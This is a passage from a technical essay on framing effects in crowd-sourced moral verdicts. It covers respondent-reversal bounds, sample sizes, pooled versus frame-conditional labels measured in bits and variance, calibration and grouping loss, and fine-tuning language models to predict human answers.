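- a share *c* would say it only to "killing"
- a share *d* would say it to neither

The experiment shows that a + b = 70% and a + c = 30%, so b − c = 40%. The share who would reverse their verdict is b + c, which equals 40% + 2c. This share is smallest, at 40%, when c = 0, meaning that nobody reacts to the wording in the unusual direction. Since a + c = 30%, c can be at most 30%, and at that value everyone reverses, 70% in one direction and 30% in the other. The true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

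For any two versions with shares p₁ and p₂ saying "permissible", the share r who would reverse satisfies

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ r ≤ min(p₁ + p₂, 2 − p₁ − p₂)

In case B, where both shares are 50%, the share of people whose verdict changes can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The framing gap can therefore be zero even if the wording changes everyone's verdict, as long as equal numbers switch in each direction.

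Demaree-Cotton treats the lower limit on the share of people whose verdicts change as the actual share. In her example, 90% of people call an act right in one framing and 20% in another, and she infers that 70% would have judged differently in the other framing. This assumes that nobody would call the act right only in the second framing. Without that assumption, the share could be as high as 90%.

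Showing everyone both versions measures all four shares directly, but the first answer may influence the second. People may repeat their first answer to be consistent. They may also guess the purpose of the study, a worry that Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It’s not right but it’s permitted*, raise about an earlier experiment. Seeing two cases together can also change how people judge them. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, asked people about killing one person directly to save many and killing one indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but as better when they judged them together. The study compared two different acts rather than two versions of one case, but its result is a reason not to show people both versions together when collecting verdicts for labels.

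People do not always give the same answer twice, even when the framing stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people rate six life-and-death dilemmas and then rate them again about a week later. They changed only the characters' names, to make the stories harder to recognise. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, ranging from 8% for the most stable dilemma to 20% for the least. Most of these reversals came from people who did not report changing their minds through further thought or discussion. A study of reversals therefore needs a control group that sees the same version twice. If 54% of people reverse between "saving" and "killing" and 14% reverse between "saving" and "saving", the wording accounts for roughly 40 points and ordinary instability for the rest.

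Effect sizes from the two designs are not comparable either. McDonald and colleagues found an average of 0.67 when people saw both versions and 0.50 when they saw one, but the first figure divides the average change by the standard deviation of people's individual changes, while the second divides by the standard deviation of their answers. If a person's two answers correlate at 0.66, the average that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found over a week, the standard deviation of individual changes is √(2 × (1 − 0.66)) = 0.82 times that of the answers. The same shift would then give an effect size of 0.50 when people see one version and 0.61 when they see both.

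A builder can get most of the benefits of both designs by assigning each respondent a first version at random and showing the other version a week later. The labels should come only from the first answers, which form a clean experiment because each respondent has seen just one version. The second answers show who reversed and whether the first judgement influenced the second. If 30% of those who read the "killing" version first call the act permissible and 45% of those who read it second do, having already judged the case has probably raised the share by 15 points.

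### How many respondents

The number of respondents needed depends mainly on the size of the gap. A common standard is 80% power, meaning that a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. The number required per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a 10-point gap near the middle of the scale, 55% against 45%, this gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 respondents per version. The 40-point gap in case A needs only a little over 20. The 9-point gap that corresponds to the corrected average for wording effects needs about 480.

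The number of verdicts needed quickly becomes impractical. A dataset of 1,000 cases with two versions each would need 780,000 verdicts to detect a 10-point gap reliably in every case.

Suppose the builder settles for 10 respondents per version. If the wording makes no difference and opinion is evenly divided, as in case B, the gap between the two samples has a standard deviation of √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) = 0.22, or 22 percentage points. About half of such cases will show a gap of 20 points or more by chance, and about 12% will show 40 points or more. Those cases would look just like case A. Statistical methods can shrink noisy gaps towards a typical value, but they cannot show which cases have a real gap.

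Even with few respondents per case, a dataset can show how framing affects verdicts on average. If 1,000 cases each have 10 respondents per version and all the answers are independent, the chance error in the average gap is only 22/√1,000, or about 0.7 points. A builder could therefore establish that "saving" makes people more lenient than "killing" across the dataset, without knowing the size of the effect in any particular case. The average only helps if the effect usually runs in one direction, because gaps of opposite sign cancel out.

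It may be wise to spend the budget unevenly, with several hundred respondents per version on a few dozen cases and fewer on the rest. Those few dozen cases would show how large the gaps between versions are and how much they vary.

### The labelling form is a framing too

Respondents react to the whole screen, including the question, the buttons and the order of the tasks. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity* by randomly assigning 917 people, each to one of five versions of a form for labelling 3,000 tweets. They labelled hate speech and offensive language, not moral dilemmas. Each form collected three labels of each kind per tweet, from people who had read the same definitions.

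Kern and colleagues compared five forms for labelling tweets as hate speech or offensive language. One form put both labels on a single screen. Two others asked about them on successive screens, in opposite orders. The last two had people go through all their tweets for one label and then again for the other. Across the forms, the share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share marking offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. The single screen produced the lowest share of both. People may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have made them distinguish more sharply between the two, but Kern and colleagues could not tell which.

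When people went through the tweets twice, once for each label, they applied each label more often if it came first. They marked 33.5% of tweets as hate speech on a first pass and 31.8% on a second, and 59.0% as offensive on a first pass and 54.4% on a second. Boredom or fatigue might explain the difference, though the experiment did not test for either.

Some individual tweets also got different labels on different forms. For hate speech, agreement between the majority labels from different forms was between 0.48 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a majority of three people is unstable, and without a second set of labels from the same form, we can't tell how much of the disagreement the forms caused. The differences in the overall shares are better evidence that the form affects the labels.

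In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 44,900 human ratings and had seven language models label the same tweets three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the model gave the two labels together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

Reiter and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.91 across repeated runs of one design and 0.76 across different designs. If each set of labels marked half the tweets, those values would mean agreement on about 95% and 88% of them. The drop of 0.15 is only a rough measure, because the first median uses Fleiss' kappa, which compares all three runs at once, and the second uses Cohen's kappa, which compares two designs at a time. Random variation between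 runs is unlikely to explain the drop, because the comparison across designs used the majority label from three runs. A builder who only repeats one design would therefore overestimate how stable the labels are.

Language models are also a poor substitute for testing a form on people. Asking for both labels together made people mark 6.0 percentage points fewer tweets as offensive, but it made the models mark 2.7 points more. Across designs that did not ask for confidence, the overall share of tweets marked as offensive varied 1.4 times as much for models as for people, and the share marked as hate speech varied 1.9 times as much, although models and people were not tested on the same set of designs.

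The sizes of these effects may not carry over to moral dilemmas, but how the question is asked matters there too. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, a 2010 experiment with 15 stories, people were slightly more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal had 660 people judge dilemmas in which a small wrong would prevent a greater harm. Answers were harsher when the question was whether the person *should* do it, or whether it was the *best action*, than when it used words such as "wrong" or "impermissible". Whether the story described the act as legal or illegal affected ratings of impermissibility most.

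A builder should therefore use the same form for every version of a case, or assign forms at random within each version. If everyone who read "saving" used one form and everyone who read "killing" used another, the forms could cause part of the gap between their verdicts. Kern and colleagues found that none of their five forms was clearly the best, so they recommend deliberately including several and documenting the choices. When language models supply the labels, Reiter and colleagues would also document the model version, the prompt, the temperature setting (which controls how random the output is) and the date.

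Different layouts of one question can reasonably count as framings, and a builder may average over them. But verdicts on different question words, such as "permissible" and "should", belong in separate labels even when they concern the same text, because someone can think an act is permissible and still think the officer should not do it.

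## Calculating what a pooled label leaves out

A builder can calculate a pooled label from frame-conditional labels but not the reverse, so if only pooled labels are stored, a model can't be trained on the frame-conditional ones. With equal weights, the pooled label of 50% for case A would fit versions at 70% and 30%, 55% and 45%, or 50% each, because any two shares that add up to 100% average 50%. The possible gap is smaller when the pooled label is close to 0% or 100%. If it is 95%, neither version can be below 90%, so the framing gap is at most 10 points. Pooling can therefore hide the largest gaps when opinion on a case is closely divided.

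A builder can also pool by accident. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data a model trains on. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from its users' ratings. Perhaps 80% of the users come from high-income families, and most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which hurts the students who need it. The data doesn't record income, so the company cannot look up what the low-income users wanted.

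A dataset that records a dilemma's text but not its place in the sequence loses order effects in the same way, even though nobody decided to pool the labels.

### The loss in bits

Cross-entropy gives a way to measure what pooling loses. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The *entropy* of a verdict distribution q is its cross-entropy with itself:

H(q) = − Σ_v q(v) log₂ q(v)

Entropy measures how uncertain a randomly chosen respondent's verdict is. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, a unanimous verdict has 0, and a 70/30 split has 0.881.

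Let p_f be the verdict distribution of version f and p̄ the pooled label. A model that predicts p̄ for every version has an average cross-entropy of

Σ_f w(f) H(p_f, p̄) = − Σ_f w(f) Σ_v p_f(v) log₂ p̄(v) = − Σ_v p̄(v) log₂ p̄(v) = H(p̄)

The second step works because log₂ p̄(v) is the same for every version. We can therefore add up the weighted shares w(f) p_f(v) first, and their sum is p̄(v). A model that predicts each version's own distribution has an average cross-entropy of Σ_f w(f) H(p_f). The cost of pooling is the difference:

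H(p̄) − Σ_f w(f) H(p_f)

The pooled label leaves out 1 − 0.881, or about 0.119 bits, in case A and the same amount in case C. It leaves out 1 − 1 = 0 bits in case B, because both versions match the pooled label.

The difference is the *mutual information* between verdict and framing, which is how much knowing the framing reduces uncertainty about the verdict. It also measures how much knowing the verdict reduces uncertainty about the framing. If we learn only that a reader of case A answered "permissible", the probability that they read "saving" rises from 50% to 70%. In case B, learning the answer doesn't change the probability of either wording.

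Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a more general result, which covers cross-entropy and every other loss that is lowest, on average, for the true probabilities. They split the average loss of a prediction that ignores some information into three parts. Suppose a poorly trained model predicts 60% "permissible" for both versions of case A. Its average cross-entropy is 1.029 bits, made up as follows:

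- 0.029 bits because 60% is not the best single prediction, which would be 50%
- 0.119 bits because the model gives both versions the same prediction
- 0.881 bits because people who read the same version disagree

Further training on the pooled label can remove only the 0.029.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied this arithmetic to language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios and asked about each in six forms (three question templates, each with the two possible actions in either order). A pooled answer close to 50% can mean that a model is undecided on every form, like the respondents in case B, or that it gives confident but conflicting answers to different forms. To distinguish the two, they report the average entropy within each form and a consistency score, which is 1 minus the mutual information. Some models that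 seemed unsure about easy scenarios were giving different answers depending on the form of the question.

A loss of 0.119 bits may look small for a gap of 40 points. The loss grows roughly with the square of the gap, so small gaps cost very little:

| "Permissible", version 1 | "Permissible", version 2 | Framing gap | Cost of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.5% | 45.5% | 9 points | 0.006 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.029 bits |
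| 70% | 30% | 40 points | 0.119 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 100 points | 1 bit |

The 9-point gap corresponds to the corrected average for wording effects, and pooling it adds about a twentieth as much loss as in case A. A builder who watches only the average loss over a dataset could easily conclude that pooling does no harm. The gaps in percentage points are easier to interpret than the loss.

### The same loss as variance

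Variance gives a second measure, which is easier to check by hand. If "permissible" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0, and a share p of respondents say "permissible", the variance of their verdicts is p(1 − p). For all the verdicts on case A together, that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within either version, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The remaining 0.04 is the variance between versions, since each version's share lies 0.2 from the average and 0.2² = 0.04.

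The wording therefore accounts for 16% of the variance in case A, and disagreement among people who read the same text accounts for the other 84%. In case B, such disagreement accounts for all of the variance of 0.25. If a builder trains with squared error instead of cross-entropy, pooling case A raises the lowest achievable average loss by 0.04.

Separate labels do not reduce the 0.21. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that what counts as irreducible depends on what the analyst can observe, so a builder who also knew the respondents' moral outlooks could probably explain part of the 0.21.

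Doubling these variances gives the probability that two people disagree. Two readers of the same version of case A disagree 42% of the time. Two readers who are each given a random version disagree 50% of the time. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for language models that pick the better of two responses. It describes two imaginary judges that each pick the first response half the time overall. One picks each response half the time under every prompt. The other always picks the first response under half the prompts and always picks the second under the rest. Both judges have the same average, but the wording of the prompt affects only the second judge, whose choice it completely determines.

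Small samples inflate the estimated variance between versions. With 10 respondents per version and no real gap, as in case B, chance alone produces an average between-version variance of 0.0125, nearly a third of the true figure for case A. Feng and colleagues trace this kind of error to squaring each version's observed share. Squaring in effect compares every answer with all the answers to that version, including itself, and these self-matches inflate the measured agreement. Their correction counts agreement only between different answers.

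One test of the correction used prompts that were secretly identical, so the true figure was zero. With two repeats per prompt, the uncorrected calculation gave 0.041 for Qwen and the corrected one gave −0.005. The correction also reversed a comparison between two models. Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive to the prompt than Gemma-3 before the correction (0.025 against 0.019) but was less sensitive after it (0.005 against 0.018).

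The same correction works for human verdicts if each comes from a different person. It removes the bias but not the noise, so a figure for one case with 10 respondents per version is still unreliable and can even be negative. An average over many cases should include the negative values, because dropping them would bring the bias back.

### Right on average, wrong on every version

A model is *calibrated* if, among all the items to which it gives the same probability, the outcome occurs at that rate. A model that predicts 50% for both versions of case A is calibrated, because half of all readers say "permissible". But its prediction is 20 points too low for the "saving" version and 20 points too high for the "killing" version. A calibration check puts both versions in one group, where these errors cancel.

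*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. Of the patients to whom a calibrated classifier gives a 60% risk of cancer, 60% have cancer, but everyone in one subgroup may have it and only 20% in another. The part of the expected loss due to such differences is called *grouping loss*. In case A, it is the 0.119 bits or the 0.04.

Recalibrating the predictions afterwards will not help. Recalibration replaces each predicted number with another by a fixed rule, such as turning every 80% into 70%. The model gives both versions of case A the same number, so they will still share a number after recalibration. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that recalibration cannot reduce grouping loss unless the underlying prediction uses more information.

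The builder therefore has to check each version separately. This is hard in medicine, where we can observe whether a patient has cancer but not the patient's true risk. Perez-Lebel and colleagues can estimate only a minimum for the grouping loss, by dividing patients with the same prediction into subgroups and comparing their average outcomes. Moral verdicts are easier to check because many people judge the same version, so the builder can directly estimate the share who give each verdict. If a version has too few respondents, the builder can group all the "killing" versions for which the model predicts about 50% and compare them with the "saving" versions that have the same prediction. That comparison will miss gaps that run in opposite directions in different cases.

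An error of 20 points on each version is a serious failure if the model is supposed to predict how readers of a particular wording will answer. If the builder wanted it to disregard the wording, the model is working as intended, and the readers' answers to each version are the wrong standard.

### Changing the weights

Weighting the framings unequally can change the pooled label even if nobody changes a verdict. If the "saving" framing gets a weight of 80% and the "killing" framing 20%, the label for case A rises from 50% to 62%. Other weights can put it anywhere from 30% to 70%, while case B stays at 50% whatever the weights.

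With the 80/20 weights, pooling adds 0.077 bits to the average loss instead of 0.119, but the model's prediction is now 8 points too low for "saving" and 32 points too high for "killing". The increase is smaller because the larger error affects the version with less weight.

Scherrer and colleagues give their six question forms equal weight. They say that a natural distribution is hard to establish because it would require a model of how a typical user asks, and that the analyst has to choose the weights, which can change the conclusions. A dataset that contains only pooled labels should at least record the weights, although a later user cannot apply different ones without the separate labels.

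### A choice function with frames

Economists have studied the same problem for choices rather than verdicts. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, model people whose choices depend on presentation. An ordinary choice function takes a set of options, A (unrelated to case A), and returns the option a person picks. Salant and Rubinstein's function takes a pair, (A, f), where f is the frame, and returns c(A, f). The frame might be the order of candidates on a ballot or the option an online shop has preselected.

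An observer who sees the choices but not the frames can only list everything the person picks from A under one frame or another:

C(A) = {x : c(A, f) = x for some f}

Such a list is a *choice correspondence*. People who respond to the framings very differently can have the same one. Suppose one respondent calls the officer's act permissible after reading "saving" and wrong after reading "killing", while another does the opposite. The list for both is "permissible, wrong".

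In Salant and Rubinstein's advertising example, a shopper gives each product x a weight u(x), multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, i(x), and picks the product with the highest result. If tea has a weight of 5 and coffee a weight of 1, tea wins by 5 to 1 when each has one advertisement, but coffee wins by 6 to 5 when it has six advertisements and tea has one. Enough advertising can make any product win, so the list of products the shopper would pick under some amount of advertising always contains every product on sale and carries no information about the shopper's tastes. An observer who could also count the advertisements could work out the ratio of the two weights, because coffee overtakes tea only when it has more than five times as many advertisements.

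A pooled label is better than that, because it records how often people gave each verdict, not just whether anyone did. The advertising example is a worst case, and pooling the verdicts in case A loses far less information.

Separate records also let a builder test explanations of *why* framing matters. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) extends the approach to the shares of a population that choose each option. Suppose there are three products, any of which can carry a "best-seller" badge. With no badges, 70% of people choose the first product. That share falls to 45% if either rival alone has a badge, and to 10% if both do. A simple explanation is that each person buys the product they value most, and a badge adds to the value of the product that carries it.

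This account doesn't fit the numbers. A badge on either rival alone draws away 25% of people, so if the account were true, badges on both could draw away at most 50%. That would leave the first product with at least 20%, not 10%. The equally weighted average of the four situations is 42.5%, and that figure alone is not enough to run this test.

A builder could test moral verdicts in the same way, to see whether the effects of two wording changes add up or whether each change has a larger effect when the other is present. The test would require a separate verdict distribution for every combination of wordings.

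### The same numbers for A and C

Salant and Rubinstein define a frame as information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, so f in the notation c(A, f) is not always a frame. For example, f could be a woman for whom a matchmaker chooses a man from the set A. The right choice depends on who the woman is, so a matchmaker can rationally choose differently for different women, and they exclude this case. By the same definition, the ambulance in case C is not a frame.

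The arithmetic does not enforce the exclusion, because the entropies, variances and calibration errors depend only on the verdict shares and weights, which are the same for cases A and C. Pooling loses 0.119 bits in both cases, but the lost information concerns a choice of verb in A and whether the injured child had another way to reach hospital in C.

Collecting verdicts under more framings would not solve this. In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) describe a person who chooses option c over option a on Mondays and a over c on Fridays. The record is complete, but we can't tell from it which option the person really prefers without an assumption about why the day matters. The person may look through the options in alphabetical order, take the first that seems good enough, and have higher standards on Mondays. If so, they prefer c.

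Rankings can mislead even when they agree across circumstances. In another of their examples, a person ranks b above a on both occasions, but one assumption about how people make mistakes implies that the person actually prefers a.

One option is to trust the people whose verdicts do not change with the framing. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows that, under added assumptions, an analyst can identify the preferences of people who choose consistently across frames. We cannot tell how many such people there are from the separate labels for case A, because anywhere from none to 60% of respondents might give both versions the same verdict. In case C, consistency is not a good reason to trust a verdict, since someone who gives the same verdict with and without the ambulance may have overlooked it.

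## Training on a separate label for each framing

To train on frame-conditional labels, a builder gives the model each version as its respondents saw it, with their verdicts as the target. Wording and point of view need no special treatment because both are part of the text. Anyone who fine-tunes a model (continues training an existing one) on raw verdicts is therefore already using frame-conditional labels for these framings, even if they never considered framing.

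### Framings that the text leaves out

Order is different because a dilemma's text is the same wherever it appears in a series. If the model sees only that text, the raw verdicts act as a pooled label, which is 50% for the switch dilemma in Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment.

Any other unrecorded influence on the verdicts has the same effect. Changing "you" to "John" in the trolley switch case, for instance, shifted students' and philosophers' verdicts in opposite directions. A builder who mixes equal numbers of students and philosophers without recording which is which will get 77% for both versions, hiding the framing gap within each group.

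A builder can include the order of the dilemmas in the input in two ways. The first is a short tag, such as "judged after Push". Tags are easy to add, and when the model is in use the builder can set the tag to "judged first" for every question, which holds the order constant. But the model can learn little from tags about sequences missing from the data. The second way is to include the preceding dilemmas in full, so that the model can learn, for instance, that a similar dilemma has more influence than an unrelated one. But the model's verdicts may then also show order effects when a user asks about several dilemmas in one conversation.

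Including respondents' earlier *answers* changes what the model predicts. Of the 25 people who judged Push first, 20 rejected it and five accepted it. Later, 15% of those who rejected it approved of the switch, as did all five who accepted it. A model given the earlier answer should predict 15% or 100%, and neither is the label for that order. To recover the label, the builder has to weight the two predictions by how often people give each earlier answer: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 100% = 32%.

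### Predicting answers in social science experiments

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models in this format on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Each prompt gives a person's demographic profile, the text they read and the question, and the model predicts their answer. The text depends on which of the experiment's alternative treatments, or conditions, the person received, and two wordings of a moral case would be two conditions.

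They rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and human distributions of answers. This is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no question, it is the difference between the predicted and actual shares of yes answers, so predicting 50% for a version where 70% of people said yes gives a distance of 0.20.

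| New to the model | Model | Before fine-tuning | After | Even spread of answers | Resampled human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in known studies | Llama 3 8B | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| Questions in known studies | Llama 3 8B | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.086 |
| Whole studies | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.125 |

The last column shows how far a random redraw of the human answers lies from the full set, which roughly indicates how noisy the data are. For the first two rows, the researchers also trained the model to write a few sentences of reasoning before its answer. This training made the fine-tuned Qwen model worse on entirely new studies (0.164).

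Before fine-tuning, both models predicted the human answers less accurately than an even spread over the scale did. After fine-tuning, their predictions for new conditions were closer to the human answers than a random redraw was, but the gain on new studies was much smaller. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models may already capture how a change of condition shifts people's answers but get the baseline for a given question wrong. Training on other conditions of the same study provides that baseline.

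This makes the 0.063 less informative about framing than it looks. If a wording effect is 9 points, in line with the corrected average, and the two versions are at 54.5% and 45.5%, a model that ignores the wording and predicts 50% for both is off by only 0.045 on each. A model could therefore match the best result in the table without learning anything about an ordinary framing effect. Checking whether it has learned the effect would require comparing the predicted gap between conditions with the human gap.

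Many of the conditions also differ in substance. In one prompt, Emily's university covers the costs her family can't pay, so she will graduate with no debt. Respondents say how likely they would be to recommend that she study history. Debt is a fact about her situation that is sensible to consider, like the ambulance in case C. The dataset identifies each condition but doesn't record which differences are relevant, so training treats a change in Emily's finances the same way as a change of verb.

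A builder who repeats this kind of test should score distributions rather than individual answers. Fine-tuning brought Qwen's distributions closer to the human ones but reduced its accuracy on individuals from 72.9% to 69.5%. Case A shows why this can happen. A model that always answers "permissible" to the "saving" version agrees with 70% of that version's readers. A model that answers "permissible" at random 70% of the time reproduces the label perfectly but agrees with only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them.

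### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues used a similar method for psychology experiments in *Centaur* (2024), which *Nature* published as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each prompt is a transcript of one person's whole session, so it includes the earlier trials and the person's answers in order. Only the human responses count towards the loss.

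On people who were not in its training data, Centaur's average cross-entropy was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists designed for the tasks. It also did well on moral decision-making, which the training data did not cover. However, predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than reproducing the effect of an experimental treatment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a game in which the better of two options changes halfway through. A model that only repeats the player's last choice will be right on most turns, but if it plays by itself, it never switches options.

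Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur respond to its own earlier choices. In such a game, some runs never adapted to the change. In another task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur did not reproduce this difference, even though the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported a human-like level of exploration from Centaur on the same task. The disagreement matters here because a framing gap is also a difference between conditions. To get an order effect from a model of this kind, a builder also has to have it answer the earlier dilemmas itself or weight its predictions as in the Push example.

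*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a different worry, that a model that can predict choices from the pattern of earlier choices may make little use of what the participant read. Such a model couldn't learn framing effects. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on eight models smaller than Centaur and trained on the same data. Without the task instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. Also replacing the details of the stimuli and feedback with placeholders, such as "a shape", pushed them slightly below chance.

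So these models do use the content of the text, which is necessary for learning a framing effect. However, swapping "save" for "kill" is a much smaller change than blanking out every stimulus. Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. This hardly changed the predictions in a task with independent trials, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer. Models can evidently learn from data whether order carries information, although neither task tests whether judging one dilemma affects the judgment of the next.

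None of these experiments compares a model's gap between two wordings of a moral case with the human gap. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) offers a closer comparison for political messages, using models prompted to play survey respondents but not fine-tuned on human answers. It reports that news-style frames on subjects such as crime and health care moved people's answers by 0.10 standard deviations on average, and simulated answers by 0.31 to 0.64. The Qwen model's pattern of effects across frames and topics was close to the human pattern (a correlation of 0.81 to 0.85), but the effects were several times too large.

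Agreement across a broad set of cases can hide an error like this. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. A model can score that well by rating serious wrongs as worse than trivial ones, however it rates two wordings of the same wrong.

Training on human verdicts gives a model direct evidence of how large the gaps are, so it should help correct exaggerated effects. The starting model matters too. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions or to reason predicted people's responses slightly worse than their base models did (d = 0.11 and 0.14). They suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite human biases. Further training can also make a model more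 human-like, as Centaur improved on its starting model by d = 0.28 in tasks it had not seen. A builder who wants faithful predictions should probably start from a base model and test again after any further training.

### Why keep the framings apart

Separate labels are most clearly useful for prediction. A hospital choosing between two wordings of a consent form needs to know how patients will react to each, and an average over the two is useless for that. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish the biases of the people being simulated from errors in the simulation itself. If English people have a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of English opinion must include that mistake. By the same reasoning, a simulation of readers of case A should answer 70% under the "saving" framing and 30% under the "killing" framing, whether or not those readers are consistent.

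Separate labels also preserve differences that nobody noticed. If the builder of case C overlooked the ambulance and filed the two texts as versions of one case, a pooled label would teach the model to ignore the ambulance. With separate labels, the model still learns that people judge the man more harshly once an ambulance has arrived. This is a considerable advantage in a dataset of 100,000 cases, where no one can examine every pair of texts closely.

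Training on separate labels also makes mistakes easier to repair afterwards. The builder can average the model's separate predictions later, just as they could average stored labels, but a model trained only on the average would have to be retrained to predict a verdict for each framing.

These are good reasons to keep the framings apart in a model that predicts people. They are weaker for a model that gives advice.

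### When a prediction becomes advice

The loss function does not distinguish a bias from a reason. A model's prediction m usually comes from an internal score z, the log-odds log(m/(1 − m)). The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to z is m − q, where q is the recorded share. If the model starts at 50% for both versions of case A, the slope is −0.2 for "saving" and +0.2 for "killing", so training raises the first prediction and lowers the second. The slopes are the same for case C, so training pushes the model to respond to the verb in A as strongly as to the ambulance in C.

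A model can apply what it learns from case A to cases that nobody has judged. In case A, changing "saving" to "killing" cuts the odds of "permissible" from 70:30 to 30:70, a factor of about 5.4. If the model learns that "killing" always divides the odds by 5.4, it would predict that 62% of people would accept a new case under "killing" when 90% would accept it under "saving". Real models may not follow so exact a rule. With few respondents, the gap in a single case may be due to chance, but a tendency that runs through thousands of cases can still be detected, and a model is likely to learn it well.

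Training on written reasoning could make the problem harder to see. In the study by Kolluri and colleagues, another language model wrote the reasoning after being shown the respondent's answer. For case A, that model would have to explain why the officer acted permissibly in one version and wrongly in the other. It would probably cite the five lives in the first and the dead sailor in the second, without mentioning the change of verb. A model trained on such explanations would learn to give plausible reasons for a verdict that depends on the wording.

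Whoever words the question can then steer the answer. In case A, a user who wants to hear "permissible" can write "saving". If the system reports only the majority verdict, even the ordinary 9-point gap is enough to flip it, since 54.5% becomes "permissible" and 45.5% becomes "wrong". The effect can also go unnoticed. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found that loss wording in a standard problem moved the probabilities of Jev, a model that makes decisions for other software, by about 34 points but changed its chosen answer in only 3% of responses.

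This can happen without any manipulation, because users' choice of words often reflects what they already think. Suppose users who approve of the officer write "saving" 80% of the time, and users who disapprove write "killing" 80% of the time. The first group will get an average answer of 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% "permissible", and the second group 38%. Each group gets some support for the opinion it already held, even though both described the same act.

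Anthis and colleagues describe a similar pattern in *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please its user. A model may answer "I should go to the restaurant instead of the movie, right?" differently if the restaurant and the movie are swapped. They point out that an assistant and a simulator need different training, since the agreeable manner that suits an assistant makes it a poor imitation of people. The reverse holds for framing effects, which a simulator should reproduce but an adviser should avoid unless the wording conveys something relevant.

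A model trained this way also gives no verdict on the case itself. It has learned p(v|x,f), which always depends on a framing. Someone who asks whether the officer acted permissibly wants an answer about x, and the model can't give one until somebody chooses which framings to consider and how to weight them.

### Asking about several framings at once

One reply to these objections is that the averaging can wait until someone uses the model. The system rewrites the user's question in several framings, gets a prediction m(v|x,f) for each, and reports

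Σ_f w(f) m(v|x,f)

If the model's predictions for each framing are accurate, averaging them with the same weights used for pooling gives the pooled label. The average is also less sensitive to some errors than the separate predictions are. If the model exaggerates the gap in case A and predicts 80% and 20%, the average is still 50%. Errors in the same direction on both versions don't cancel, so predictions of 80% and 40% give an average of 60%.

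The system can also show the separate predictions. A user who sees "70% under one description, 30% under another" learns that opinion on the officer depends on the wording, which a single figure of 50% would hide. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends testing a model with the question worded in more than one way. In that study, most of the models still showed the framing effect when given more information.

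A simpler method is to tell the model to disregard the wording and answer once. But no respondent judged a case under that instruction, so the training data contain no label for it. The model may follow the instruction because of its other training, or it may keep responding to the verb. Models of this type are also much less reliable on kinds of task they weren't trained on. Oh and Gobet's eight models had average losses between 0.51 and 0.54 on familiar experiments, and between 0.79 and 1.03 on new ones.

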